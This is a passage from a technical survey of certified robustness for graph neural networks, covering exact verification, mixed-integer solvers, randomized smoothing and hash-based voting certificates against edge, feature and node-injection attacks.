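The attacker wants the walker to spend as much time as possible at nodes with low margins. This is a Markov decision process, a standard kind of planning problem in which one picks an action in every state to maximise a long-run reward. The states here are the nodes, and an action is a choice of which outgoing edges to switch on or off. If the only limit is a budget for each node, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the exact optimum:

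1. Start with any allowed set of edits.
2. Solve a system of linear equations to find how much reward a walker can expect from each node before the next jump back.
3. At every node, switch the edges that would improve the attacker's reward most, up to that node's budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set of edits stops changing.

The same edits are optimal for every target node, so one run for each ordered pair of classes is enough for the whole graph. Cora-ML, with seven classes, needs 42 runs. Because the answer is exact, every node without a certificate is provably vulnerable. With 10,000 changeable edges, the algorithm needed a few iterations and a few seconds.

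A global budget makes the problem much harder. With per-node budgets, the attacker can choose edits at each node independently, but under a global budget, an edit used at one node is no longer available elsewhere, so the attacker has to compare combinations. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the task of choosing the k links that raise a web page's PageRank the most. It is also W[1]-hard, so a small budget probably doesn't make it easy. Researchers don't expect any algorithm to have a run time that is polynomial in the size of the graph with an exponent that doesn't depend on the budget.

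The method therefore computes a bound. The exact problem counts each edit as one against the attacker's budget. The relaxed problem counts it as the walker's visits to the edited node divided by the most visits that any allowed graph could produce there. Since this fraction never exceeds one, the relaxed problem allows at least as many edits as the exact one, so a positive margin still proves that the prediction is robust. The relaxed problem is a linear program, and in tests on random graphs its run time grew in proportion to the number of edges.

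These results depend on the experiments' threat model. The attacker could not change a set of edges that keeps the whole graph connected. For a node with d edges, the attacker could change at most d − 11 + s edges, or none if that number is negative, where s is the attack strength. At s = 10 the limit is d − 1 edges, but at s = 6 it is zero for any node with five or fewer edges.

Robust training raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13%. On CiteSeer, it also raised the clean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function. Lowering α also helped, because the walker then stays closer to the target node and other nodes have less influence. Accuracy fell by at most 0.5% for any α tested.

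### Changed edges inside the layers

Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, explain why methods for ordinary neural networks don't carry over easily to GCNs. Those methods assume that each layer is linear apart from its ReLUs. A GCN uses its edges in every layer, and the message that an edge carries may already have changed in the layer before. When edges can change, the layer therefore multiplies two unknowns, the edge and the message, so it is no longer linear.

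Zügner and Günnemann followed up in 2020 with certificates for GCNs that cover only removed edges. As Hojny and colleagues point out, this restriction keeps the problem small, because removing edges can't bring new nodes into the target's neighbourhood. A single added edge could bring in any node, even in a graph with thousands. Jin and colleagues certified GCNs for graph classification in the same year. According to *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), their proof again uses a dual problem, together with convex envelopes, which replace a difficult function with the closest convex one that never exceeds it. Both methods work only for GCNs.

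### Exact answers from mixed-integer solvers

Hojny and colleagues keep the yes-or-no choices instead of relaxing them away. Their models follow GraphSAGE, a type of GNN that sums the neighbours' messages without the degree weights of a GCN. Each possible edge gets a variable A that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The message m along the edge has to equal the sender's value x in the first case and zero in the second. If x is known to lie between L and U, four linear inequalities enforce this:

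$$L A \le m \le U A, \qquad x - U(1-A) \le m \le x - L(1-A)$$

The first pair of constraints forces m to be 0 when A = 0, and the second pair forces m to equal x when A = 1. Each ReLU has its own 0/1 variable that switches it on or off. The result is a mixed-integer program, which has both continuous and whole-number variables. Its minimum is the exact worst-case margin.

A solver handles such a program by branch and bound. It first lets the 0/1 variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the solver can discard the case. Otherwise it picks a variable, splits the case into one where the variable is 0 and one where it is 1, and bounds the margin in each. Unless time runs out, the search either proves that the margin stays positive everywhere or finds an actual attack.

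The search is faster when L and U are close together. A naive calculation assumes that every harmful edge could be present at once. Hojny and colleagues instead start from the node's real neighbours and apply only as many harmful changes as its budget allows. In their six-node illustration, the naive range for one node's next value is −9 to 9, and a budget of three changes narrows it to −4 to 9. After the solver has fixed four edges during its search, recalculating narrows the range to −1 to 4.

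They tested this on molecules from MUTAG, which average 18 nodes, and protein graphs from ENZYMES, which average 33. The GNNs had three layers. Each instance was one graph at one of ten global budgets, from 1% to 10% of the number of edges, and had a time limit of two hours.

| Graphs | Solver | Mean time, naive → tightened bounds | Solved, naive → tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | SCIP (open source) | 606 s → 231 s | 5,579 → 5,831 of 5,915 |
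| ENZYMES | Gurobi (commercial) | 86 s → 75 s | 5,892 → 5,895 of 5,915 |
| MUTAG | SCIP | 680 s → 196 s | 1,575 → 1,589 of 1,589 |
| MUTAG | Gurobi | 35 s → 60 s | 1,589 → 1,589 of 1,589 |

Tighter bounds slowed Gurobi down on MUTAG. Most of those instances are not robust, so the solver only needs to find an attack, and better bounds don't help much with that. On the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer, with two-layer models and only removals allowed, checking each node took a fraction of a second. The time needed for an exact proof depends more on the number of edges that could change than on the size of the graph.

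In the table, 60% of the ENZYMES instances (3,549) were robust, but only 3% of the MUTAG instances (44) were. The ENZYMES figure overstates the robustness of those models because Hojny and colleagues check only one rival class for each graph, the next in numerical order. That check gives a full certificate for MUTAG, which has two classes, but leaves four rivals unchecked for ENZYMES, which has six.

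The "exact" results are also subject to numerical error. Solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, so they can compute a margin very close to zero as either positive or negative. Across ten budgets, the table omits the instances on which the solvers contradicted each other, which are 85 of 6,000 for ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 (15%) for MUTAG.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a verifier that can check all rival classes at once and also covers GNNs that take the maximum or mean of their neighbours' messages. GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer, along with proven ranges for that layer's inputs. If no rival class can outscore the predicted class within those ranges, the prediction is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise, it adds the preceding layer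 and tries again. This saves the most computation in node classification, where each earlier layer involves many more nodes. For three-layer models with summed messages and up to two deleted edges, GNNev solved every task within 40 seconds on Cora and within 120 seconds on CiteSeer.

Exact verification also finds realistic weaknesses. One feature in a fraud-detection graph built from Amazon data is the length of a user's name, which a fraudster can easily choose. Liu and colleagues found that varying this length between 1 and 10 could flip 29.1% of the predictions they tested on a model with mean aggregation.

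Added edges remain a problem for GNNev. The user has to list the edges that might change, the proof covers only those edges, and the run time grows quickly with the length of the list. In their experiments with additions, Liu and colleagues sampled a few possible new edges for each node. They also mention RobLight, a newer verifier that is faster than GNNev but handles only edge changes and doesn't produce the proof records that mixed-integer solvers can supply.

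### Passing whole sets through the network

Another family of methods describes all allowed inputs as one geometric set and passes that set through the network. At every layer, the new set must contain everything the layer could output for those inputs. If the predicted class has the highest score at every point in the final set, the prediction is certified.

The shape of the sets determines how tight the result is. Separate ranges for each variable take little computation, but they lose the connections between variables. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, range arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. Chen and colleagues use polyhedra, which keep such connections as linear inequalities, and can also use the results for robust training. Zonotopes keep the connections by writing every variable as a combination of shared unknowns. Polynomial zonotopes also allow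 products of these unknowns, which suits graphs because an uncertain edge multiplies an uncertain message. In 2025, Ladner and colleagues applied set-based verification to GCNs with uncertain features and edges.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) compares a newer tool, GNNV, with the polynomial-zonotope tool CORA on graph classification. It also verifies GNNs for power-flow tasks that use numerical edge features. A high share of outputs passed verification at every graph size, and uncertainty in the edge features made almost no difference. This is a milder threat than the ones above because the edges stay in place and only their features vary.

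### What no algorithm can verify

All these methods start from one observed graph and a finite budget. A broader guarantee would cover every possible input, for example that a classifier never labels a certain kind of molecule harmless, whatever its size. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm can check such guarantees for every graph classifier. The result assumes that graphs can be arbitrarily large, nodes can have enough neighbours and their features can carry enough information. It applies to GNNs that sum the messages from each node's neighbours and use ReLU networks, as many GNNs used in practice do.

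The proof uses a puzzle with tiles that have one word on top and another below. The tiles must be laid in a row, with repeats allowed, so that both lines spell the same text. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order first, third, first, second gives "aabbaaabb" on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Sälzer and Lange show how to turn any set of tiles into a GNN that outputs exactly zero if and only if its input graph encodes a solution. A program that could always determine whether some graph makes a GNN output zero could therefore decide whether any set of tiles has a solution, so no such program can exist.

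Node classifiers can be verified if there is a limit on how many neighbours a node can have. A model with k layers uses only information within k steps of the target node. Any such neighbourhood can be unfolded into a tree of depth k that gives the same output, and the limit on neighbours leaves only finitely many tree shapes. For each shape the connections are fixed, so the GNN becomes an ordinary ReLU network, which existing algorithms can verify. The node features may be real numbers, as long as linear inequalities describe the allowed values.

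This result doesn't require a limit on the graph's size, but the limit on neighbours matters. Sälzer and Lange note that verification becomes impossible even for node classifiers if the inputs must contain a node connected to all others, because the classifier can check the whole graph through that node. They leave open the cases between these two results.

The impossibility result does not apply to the certificates in this section, including those for graph classification. A finite budget on a fixed graph allows only finitely many sets of edges, so exact verification is always computable, though it may take far too long. Liu and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard in general even for ordinary neural networks.

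### Why each proof fits one kind of model

Every method here starts from the formula of a layer, so a different formula needs a different proof. The exact PageRank certificates require that the model use edges only after the neural network has finished, so they don't work for a GCN, which uses edges earlier. Liu and colleagues had to derive new bounds for maximum and mean aggregation, although the rest of the GNN stayed the same.

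A small difference between two architectures can make a proof for one invalid for the other. Hojny and colleagues verify a two-layer model by keeping only the part of the graph within two steps of the target node. This would be wrong for a two-layer GCN, which weights messages by node degree. Removing an edge between a node two steps from the target and a node three steps away changes the nearer node's degree, which changes the weight of a message that reaches the target.

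Deeper models are also harder to certify, because the bounds widen from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues observed this most strongly in models that sum their messages. The models tested in this section have only two or three layers, except for the PageRank models, which have a separate averaging step.

The proofs also hold only for the weights they were computed from, so they don't cover poisoning, which includes any edit to the triples a KGE is trained on. Mixed-integer proofs about training must treat the weights as additional unknowns. Certificates from random noise don't depend on architecture, because they need only the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the graph.

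## Certificates from random noise on the graph

Randomized smoothing certifies a GNN by running it on thousands of randomly altered copies of a graph and counting the answers, without analysing the model's layers. If nearly all copies produce the same answer, a few edits by an attacker can't overturn the majority, because noisy copies of the attacked graph closely resemble noisy copies of the original. Bojchevski and colleagues were the first to apply this idea to GNNs. The method works for any architecture and covers inserted edges, which are hard to handle in proofs based on weights.

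### From votes to a lower bound

To certify the class of one node, the method goes through five steps:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph. Each existing edge disappears with probability p−, and each pair of unconnected nodes gains an edge with probability p+.
2. Run the base model on the copy and record the node's class.
3. Repeat this many times. The most frequent class is the smoothed model's answer.
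4. Use the votes to compute a lower bound on the probability that the base model gives this class on a noisy copy.
5. Calculate how far this probability could fall if an attacker edited the graph before the noise. With two classes, the prediction has a certificate if the probability stays above one half.

Step 4 is necessary because nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy to find the true probability. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. At 99% confidence, its lower bound is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 1% of the time. If 9,550 of 10,000 copies vote for a class, the bound is about 0.95. If all n copies agree, the bound is $0.01^{1/n}$, which is 0.955 for 100 copies and 0.9995 for 10,000 but never reaches 1.

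Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 noisy copies to pick the class and another million to estimate its probability. Using the same copies for both could bias the estimate upwards, since the class may have been picked partly by luck. They also train the base model on noisy graphs, because a model trained only on clean graphs tends to give less consistent predictions under noise. Averaging over up to 100 noisy copies per training step brought no improvement over using one.

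### The worst model that fits the votes

Take two classes, p+ = 0.01, p− = 0.6 and a lower bound of 0.95. Suppose the attacker inserts one edge. The noisy copies then fall into two groups:

| Noisy copies | From the original graph | From the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new edge | 99% | 60% |
| With the new edge | 1% | 40% |

The noise treats all other pairs of nodes identically in both cases, so the attack changes only the sizes of the groups. The votes guarantee that the class wins on 95% of the original's noisy copies, but not which copies those are. In the worst case, they all lack the new edge, since that is the group that shrinks. The class then keeps at least

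$$0.95 \times \frac{0.60}{0.99} = 0.576$$

of the votes on the attacked graph, so the prediction has a certificate for one insertion. A second inserted edge multiplies the share by 0.60/0.99 again, which leaves 0.349. That is too low for a certificate.

Deleting an edge does much less damage. The noise already removes that edge from 60% of the original's copies, and the attack raises this to 99%. In the worst case, the class wins on all copies that still have the edge, which shrink from 40% to 1%. Its remaining 55 percentage points come from the other group, which grows. The guaranteed share is

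$$0.01 + 0.55 \times \frac{0.99}{0.60} = 0.918$$

The same calculation for larger numbers of edits gives:

| Edges changed | Guaranteed share after insertions | Guaranteed share after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.629 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.389 |

The same votes therefore certify four deletions but only one insertion, because the test runs cover deletions better than insertions. Most copies of the original graph lack any given one of its edges, so the votes contain plenty of evidence about the model's behaviour without that edge. Only 1% of these copies contain a particular new edge, compared with 40% of the attacked graph's copies. The votes provide almost no evidence about the model's predictions on those 40%, so the proof has to assume the worst case for them.

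This argument is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. For each noisy graph, one divides its probability under the original by its probability under the attacked graph. The worst model gives the class its votes where this ratio is highest, because those graphs lose the most weight. For an attacker who adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$, the ratio is

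$$\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q}$$

where q is the number of the attacker's positions at which the noisy graph differs from the original. Every other position cancels out. All noisy graphs therefore fall into just $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, however large the graph is. An earlier method for discrete data used a number of groups that grew with the square of the input size. On ImageNet pictures, Bojchevski and colleagues cut the time for this step from four days to 2.5 milliseconds with the same certified accuracy.

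With more than two classes, the most likely class can have a probability below one half. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* therefore compares a lower bound on that class's probability with an upper bound on the probability of the next most likely class. All the bounds must hold at once, so the paper splits the permitted error probability equally among the classes. It proves that, when the noise flips every pair with the same probability, no method that uses only these bounds can certify more edits.

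### The same noise for every pair

*Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses such uniform noise. Community detection divides a graph into densely connected groups, such as users with shared interests. An attacker may want to split a set of nodes that belong together, or merge nodes that belong apart. Jia and colleagues reduce both cases to the yes-or-no question of whether the algorithm puts all the chosen nodes in one community. A certificate shows that the majority answer under noise stays the same.

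The experiments used the popular Louvain algorithm, with 10,000 noisy copies per set of nodes and 99.9% confidence. The graphs were an email network of 1,005 people, the co-authorship graph DBLP with 317,080 researchers, and a graph of 334,863 Amazon products. The attacker controlled 100 random nodes and could change only the 4,950 possible connections between them. The noise flipped each of these with probability 0.3, changing about 1,500 connections. Without this restriction, the same noise would add about 15 billion connections to DBLP, which has one million.

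Less noise gave higher accuracy when there was no attack, but it made certified accuracy fall faster as the attacker's budget grew. Larger sets of nodes were harder to certify against splitting and easier to certify against merging, since a merge succeeds only if every node ends up in the same community. The smoothed method gives an answer about one chosen set of nodes rather than a list of communities. Jia and colleagues sketch a way to build communities from such answers but leave it for future work. They also point out that a certificate can cover too many edits, because enough new edges would change which nodes really belong together.

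*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* uses the same noise for node and graph classification. With 50,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, it reports these certified accuracies:

| Task | Up to 5 edges changed | Up to 10 edges | Up to 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN, 100 test nodes | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| MUTAG, graph classification | 45% | 45% | 40% |

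Fifteen edges is a large budget on Cora, where a node has about four neighbours on average. But the attacker can change only the target node's own edges, and the noise largely obscures the node's real neighbourhood. Flipping 30% of its possible connections gives it about 800 random neighbours in every copy. At a flip probability of 0.5, the noisy edges are random, so the smoothed model can use only the node features. The researchers observe that certified accuracy is then the same at every budget.

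A useful baseline is therefore a classifier that ignores edges. Changing the edges can't affect it, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget. Smoothing a GNN with this much noise is worthwhile only if it beats that baseline. The MUTAG figures don't even beat always choosing the more common of the two classes, which would be right for at least half of the full data set. The test set has only about 19 molecules, so each one shifts the result by about five percentage points.

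### Separate noise for adding and deleting

Real graphs contain only a small fraction of their possible edges. The largest connected component of Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes, has about 0.1% of them. Flipping every pair with a probability of only 0.01 would delete only about 1% of the real edges but give each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with an average of six real ones. Larger certificates need more noise, so uniform noise either ruins the graph or certifies only a tiny radius. Bojchevski and colleagues avoid this with what they call sparsity-aware noise, which sets p+ and p− separately.

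Node features have the same problem. An average paper in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 possible words. With p+ = 0.01 and p− = 0.6, a noisy copy keeps about 20 of them and adds about 28 wrong ones. Even so, clean accuracy varied by at most two percentage points across the noise levels in the main comparison. A little noise on the features raised accuracy, probably because it works like dropout, a training technique that randomly hides part of the input.

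The gain in certified radius is large. For a GCN on Cora-ML, the average radii against changed features were:

| Noise on the features | Average radius, deletions only | Average radius, additions only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, p+ = p− = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p+ = 0.01, p− = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p+ = 0.01, p− = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p+ = 0, p− = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row again shows the asymmetry. If the noise never adds a feature, noisy copies of the original never contain the feature the attacker adds, so the proof cannot count any vote in which that feature survives. Even if the votes are unanimous, the guaranteed share after k additions is only 0.8^k. This is 0.512 for three additions and 0.41, less than half, for four, so no node can have a radius above three against additions.

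Edges are harder to certify than features, and clean accuracy falls as the noise on edges grows. In an experiment that let the attacker change both, Bojchevski and colleagues set the probability of deleting an edge to p− = 0.4 and the probability of adding one to p+ = 0.00002. A noisy copy of Cora-ML loses about 3,200 of its 7,981 edges and gains about 80. Such a small p+ preserves the graph but makes inserted edges very hard to certify. In the two-class calculation, certifying one insertion requires a lower bound above 0.99998 on the probability of the predicted class. With a million copies at 99% confidence, at most seven may vote for another class. This is one reason the method needs so many samples.

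Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the GNNs they tested is really robust, especially to changed edges. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had the highest certified ratios against changed features. APPNP, which is based on personalized PageRank, had the highest against changed edges.

Certificates against deletions also cover edges that an attacker added before anyone collected the graph, because the clean graph is the observed one minus those edges. Noise that only deletes edges (p+ = 0) suits this case well, and it significantly raised the share of nodes certified against deletions.

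Smoothing certified significantly more of 50 test nodes against removed edges than the PageRank certificates from the previous section. For added edges, the PageRank method hadn't finished after 12 hours. For changed features, smoothing did slightly better than the dual-based GCN proof on deletions and worse on additions. These results aren't entirely comparable, because smoothing certifies a smoothed version of each model, while the older methods certify the original.

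### Intercepting an attacker's messages

The feature radii above are too small to cover an attacker who controls whole nodes, since replacing one Cora-ML paper with another can change dozens of words. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* handles such attackers by blocking messages at random. It deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and independently masks all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. A masked node sends a fixed, learned vector regardless of the features the attacker gave it.

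The proof assumes that the attacker wins whenever at least one of their messages reaches the target. If Δ is the probability of this, an attack can lower the winning class's share by at most Δ and raise a rival's by at most Δ. The prediction has a certificate if

$$p_{\text{first}} - \Delta > p_{\text{second}} + \Delta$$

For a single attacker-controlled node w other than the target,

$$\Delta_w \le \Big[1 - \prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big](1-p_a)$$

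where the product runs over all paths q from w to the target that are no longer than the number of layers, and |q| is the number of edges on the path. A message travelling along a longer path has more chances to hit a deleted edge. For several nodes, $\Delta \le 1 - \prod_w (1-\Delta_w)$, taken over the nodes whose messages are most likely to arrive.

One experiment uses $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$. A message from a direct neighbour with a single path to the target gets through with probability 0.69 × 0.206 = 0.142, and one from a node two steps away with probability 0.098. If the vote is 90% to 10%, Δ must stay below 0.4, so the certificate covers three hijacked neighbours or four hijacked nodes two steps away, however many features each node has.

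These figures also have a ceiling, because Δ must be below one half even if every copy gives the same answer. With masking alone, $p_a^{\rho}$ must therefore exceed 0.5 to certify against ρ hijacked nodes, so certifying against ten requires masking more than 93% of all nodes. However, the method needs far fewer samples, because the ceiling doesn't depend on whether the model is 99% or 99.999% consistent. In one setting on Cora-ML, the certificates stopped improving after 2,000 noisy copies, which took 17 seconds plus 8 seconds of preparation. The million copies of Bojchevski and colleagues took up to 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

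Clean accuracy in the experiment with $p_a = 0.794$ was 79%, although the noise masks about four in five nodes. This is partly because a shortcut gives the model the target's own unmasked features. The shortcut removes all protection if the attacker controls the target. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, clean accuracy was only 53%.

The method gives stronger certificates on graphs with fewer edges. Pruning Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606 directed edges at test time significantly increased the certified ratio against nodes two steps away, and clean accuracy stayed high at 80%. This assumes that the attacker acts after the pruning and can't influence it. More generally, the certificate requires known edges. If an attacker can add edges, messages can travel along new paths and the calculation of Δ no longer holds.

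The main experiments also avoid a flaw in the usual evaluation of GNNs by adding the test nodes only after training. If the test nodes are present during training, a network without message passing could be trained to copy a GNN's predictions for them. It would be accurate on those nodes and completely immune to messages from their neighbours, but it would have learned little about new nodes.

### Small changes at a few nodes, and new nodes

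Message interception allows for an attacker who can rewrite a node completely. Many attackers can do less, for example change a few words in a handful of papers. For this case, several of the same researchers proposed hierarchical smoothing in 2023, which selects nodes at random and adds noise only to the features of the selected nodes. The threat model accordingly limits both the number of attacked nodes and the changes to their features.

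The proof combines the two earlier arguments. Suppose the noise selects each node with probability 0.9, the vote's lower bound is again 0.95, and the attacker deletes four features at one node. In the 10% of copies where the noise skips that node, nothing hides the attack, so the proof counts those votes as lost. At least 0.85 of the total must then come from the remaining 90%, where the winning share is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. With p+ = 0.01 and p− = 0.6 on the selected nodes, the worst model keeps 0.588 of the votes there. Overall, the class keeps at least 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.53, which is enough. This bound is weaker than the 0.63 that noise on every node would have given, but some nodes keep their original features in each copy, which can improve accuracy.

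Another kind of attacker creates new nodes, such as fake accounts, and connects them to existing ones. Masking features doesn't protect against this, because even a masked node sends a message that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* notes that deleting edges gives some protection, since a disconnected node has no influence, but that this requires knowing how the new nodes connect to the target. In 2024, Lai and colleagues proposed deleting whole nodes as well as edges and limiting how many edges each new node may have.

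That limit makes the calculation possible without knowing where the attacker connects the new nodes. Suppose the noise deletes each node with probability 0.7 and each edge with probability 0.5, and a fake account may have three edges. It can influence the target only if it survives and keeps at least one edge. The probability of this is at most

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.5^3) = 0.26$$

It is at most 0.46 for two fake accounts and 0.60 for three. A nearly unanimous vote can therefore certify robustness to two fake accounts but never three. Without a limit on edges, the bounds are 0.30 for one account and 0.51 for two, so the vote could certify robustness to only one. The noise that makes this possible removes about 70% of the nodes from every copy.

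### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so real queries also need a majority vote over many runs of the base model per graph, instead of a single run. In node classification, each run on a noisy graph provides a vote for every node, so all nodes can use the same runs. In graph classification, every new molecule needs its own noisy copies. The smoothed model can also abstain, so an application needs a rule for nodes without a prediction. In message interception, the model abstains when the lower bound for the leading class doesn't exceed the upper bound for its rival.

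The guarantee can also fail through unlucky sampling. Making the 99% confidence hold for all 2,810 Cora-ML nodes together means dividing the permitted 1% error by 2,810. In the earlier example with p+ = 0.00002, this lowers the number of dissenting votes allowed in a million from seven to one. Message interception is much less sensitive to the permitted error. With 2,000 copies, reducing it from 5% to 0.01% barely changed the certified ratio.

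*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* also describes a way to remove this error. The method keeps a fixed number of nodes in the target's neighbourhood, deletes the others, and computes the vote exactly over all possible selections. Many selections leave the same nodes connected to the target, so the model needs to run only once for each set of connected nodes. This still takes too long for large neighbourhoods.

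The number of runs is a much bigger problem for a KGE, because every noisy graph requires training a new model. If training took one minute, 10,000 votes would take a week and a million would take almost two years. Smoothing over random subsets of triples could work only with far fewer votes or with models that train quickly. Certificates from voting over separate parts of the graph require training only a fixed, much smaller number of models.

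## Certificates from voting over separate parts of the graph

A voting certificate divides the data in a fixed way instead of adding random noise. A hash function, which always turns the same string of text into the same number, assigns each edge or label to one of k parts. One model votes on each part, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one part, so it alters at most one vote. A class with a large enough lead therefore remains the prediction after a few such changes.

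Against test-time attacks, one trained model makes a prediction on each of k pieces of the input graph, and each prediction counts as one vote. Against poisoning, the operator trains k models, each on its own share of the training data. The method needs only k model runs, and k rarely exceeds 1,000. It uses no sampling, so its guarantee holds with certainty instead of at 99% confidence.

### The margin theorem

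The hash function must assign each item to a part independently of the others. If the edges were instead sorted and assigned to parts in turn, one inserted edge would move every later edge to a different part, and all k votes could change. Hashing each edge by its two node numbers avoids this, because inserting an edge doesn't move the others.

Let $n_y$ be the number of votes for class y, and y\* the winning class. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so let $t_y$ be 1 if class y would win a tie against y\* and 0 if it would lose. Suppose one change by the attacker alters at most s votes. Then r changes cannot alter the prediction if

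$$s\,r \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{\min_{y\neq y^*}\,(n_{y^*}-n_y-t_y)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem in this general form in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. It holds whether the items are images, labels, edges or triples, and it does not require them to be statistically independent.

The certificate holds because the r changes alter at most sr votes. Each altered vote can move from the winner to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. After the attack, the lead over class y is at least $n_{y^*}-n_y-2sr$, which the condition requires to be at least $t_y$. If $t_y$ is 0, the winner at least ties with y and wins any tie-break. If $t_y$ is 1, the winner stays at least one vote ahead.

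If 70 models vote 55 to 15 and s = 1, 20 altered votes can produce a 35 to 35 tie. The prediction is therefore certified against 20 changes if the leading class wins ties, and against 19 if it loses them. The bound printed in *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) can be one too large. For a vote of 54 to 15 in which the leading class wins ties, the formula gives 20, but 20 altered votes could reverse the result to 34 against 35.

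Even a unanimous vote can certify at most k/2 changes, so large certificates need many parts. No method that uses only the votes can improve on the bound, because some model would switch exactly the votes that the proof assumes will switch. Real attacks may do less damage, since two changes can fall into the same part and a model may well keep its vote after a change. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, because the proof already assumes that every change hits a different part.

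### Dividing the input graph

GNNCert applies the idea to graph classification at test time. Against an attacker who changes only edges, each part keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own share of the edges. Against an attacker who changes only features, each part keeps all the edges but only some nodes' features, with the rest set to zero. Against an attacker who does both, the model votes on every combination of an edge group and a feature group. Ten groups of each kind give 100 votes, but every edge appears in ten of the combinations, so s = 10 and a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against only five changed edges.

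*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids the combinations by dividing only the edges. In a GNN, a node without edges can't influence any other node, whatever its features are, so this division also limits the damage from changed features and from nodes that the attacker adds or deletes. On the protein graphs in PROTEINS, it certified up to 15 changes, compared with 7 for GNNCert's combined division. The count of 15 includes all the edges of any node with changed features. AGNNCert also covers node classification, which GNNCert does not.

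Both methods train the model on divided graphs as well as whole ones, for the same reason that smoothing trains it on noisy ones.

### An injected node with three edges

Suppose an attacker creates a fake account w and connects it to three users, a, b and c. Li and Wang compare two ways of dividing the graph, which differ in how many votes this attack changes.

In edge-centred division, the hash takes both ends of an edge, so the edges w–a, w–b and w–c may land in different parts, such as 2, 5 and 9. The fake account can then influence the votes of those three parts. It is also present in all the other parts, but has no edges there.

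Node-centred division splits every edge into two one-way connections and hashes only the sender to choose each connection's part. All three connections from w are therefore in the same part, say part 5. The connections from a, b and c to w may be in other parts, but w only receives messages there. The attack therefore alters at most one vote, however many edges w has.

With a margin of 20 votes, as in the example of 55 against 15, the two divisions give these certificates for node classification:

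| The attacker's change | Edge-centred: votes altered | Changes certified | Node-centred: votes altered | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge, at test time | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| One edge, before training | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| One injected node with 3 edges | 3 | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| One injected node with 50 edges | up to 50 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Under node-centred division, poisoning one edge can change two votes because the edge's two directions can fall in different parts and affect the training of two models. At test time, each direction affects only the node that receives the message, so a given target loses at most one vote. The table assumes the same margin for both divisions. In practice, the margins can differ because the models receive different pieces of the graph and vote differently, and Li and Wang say that neither division is clearly better against changed edges.

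The node-centred argument also requires that a node's messages don't depend on how many recipients it has. Li and Wang describe their GCN layer as a plain average over the incoming messages, which satisfies this requirement. If the layer also divided each message by the sender's number of outgoing connections, a new connection from a to w would weaken a's messages to its other recipients in a's part, and that part's vote could change too.

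In node classification, the proof is also limited to the influence of other nodes. Every part contains the target with its own features, so an attacker who changes those features can alter all the votes.

For graph classification, AGNNCert also deletes nodes without edges from each part, because they would still contribute to the representation of the whole graph. In node-centred division, it keeps only the nodes assigned to the part and links them all to an artificial node with empty features.

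Voting takes far less computation than smoothing. Certifying the test nodes took 7 seconds on Cora-ML and 45 seconds on PubMed. The noise method of Lai and colleagues, with 50,000 noisy graphs, took 28 minutes on Cora-ML and 17 hours on PubMed. An ordinary GCN takes about a hundredth of a second to make the same predictions on Cora-ML. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, voting over 80 parts raised the prediction time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%.

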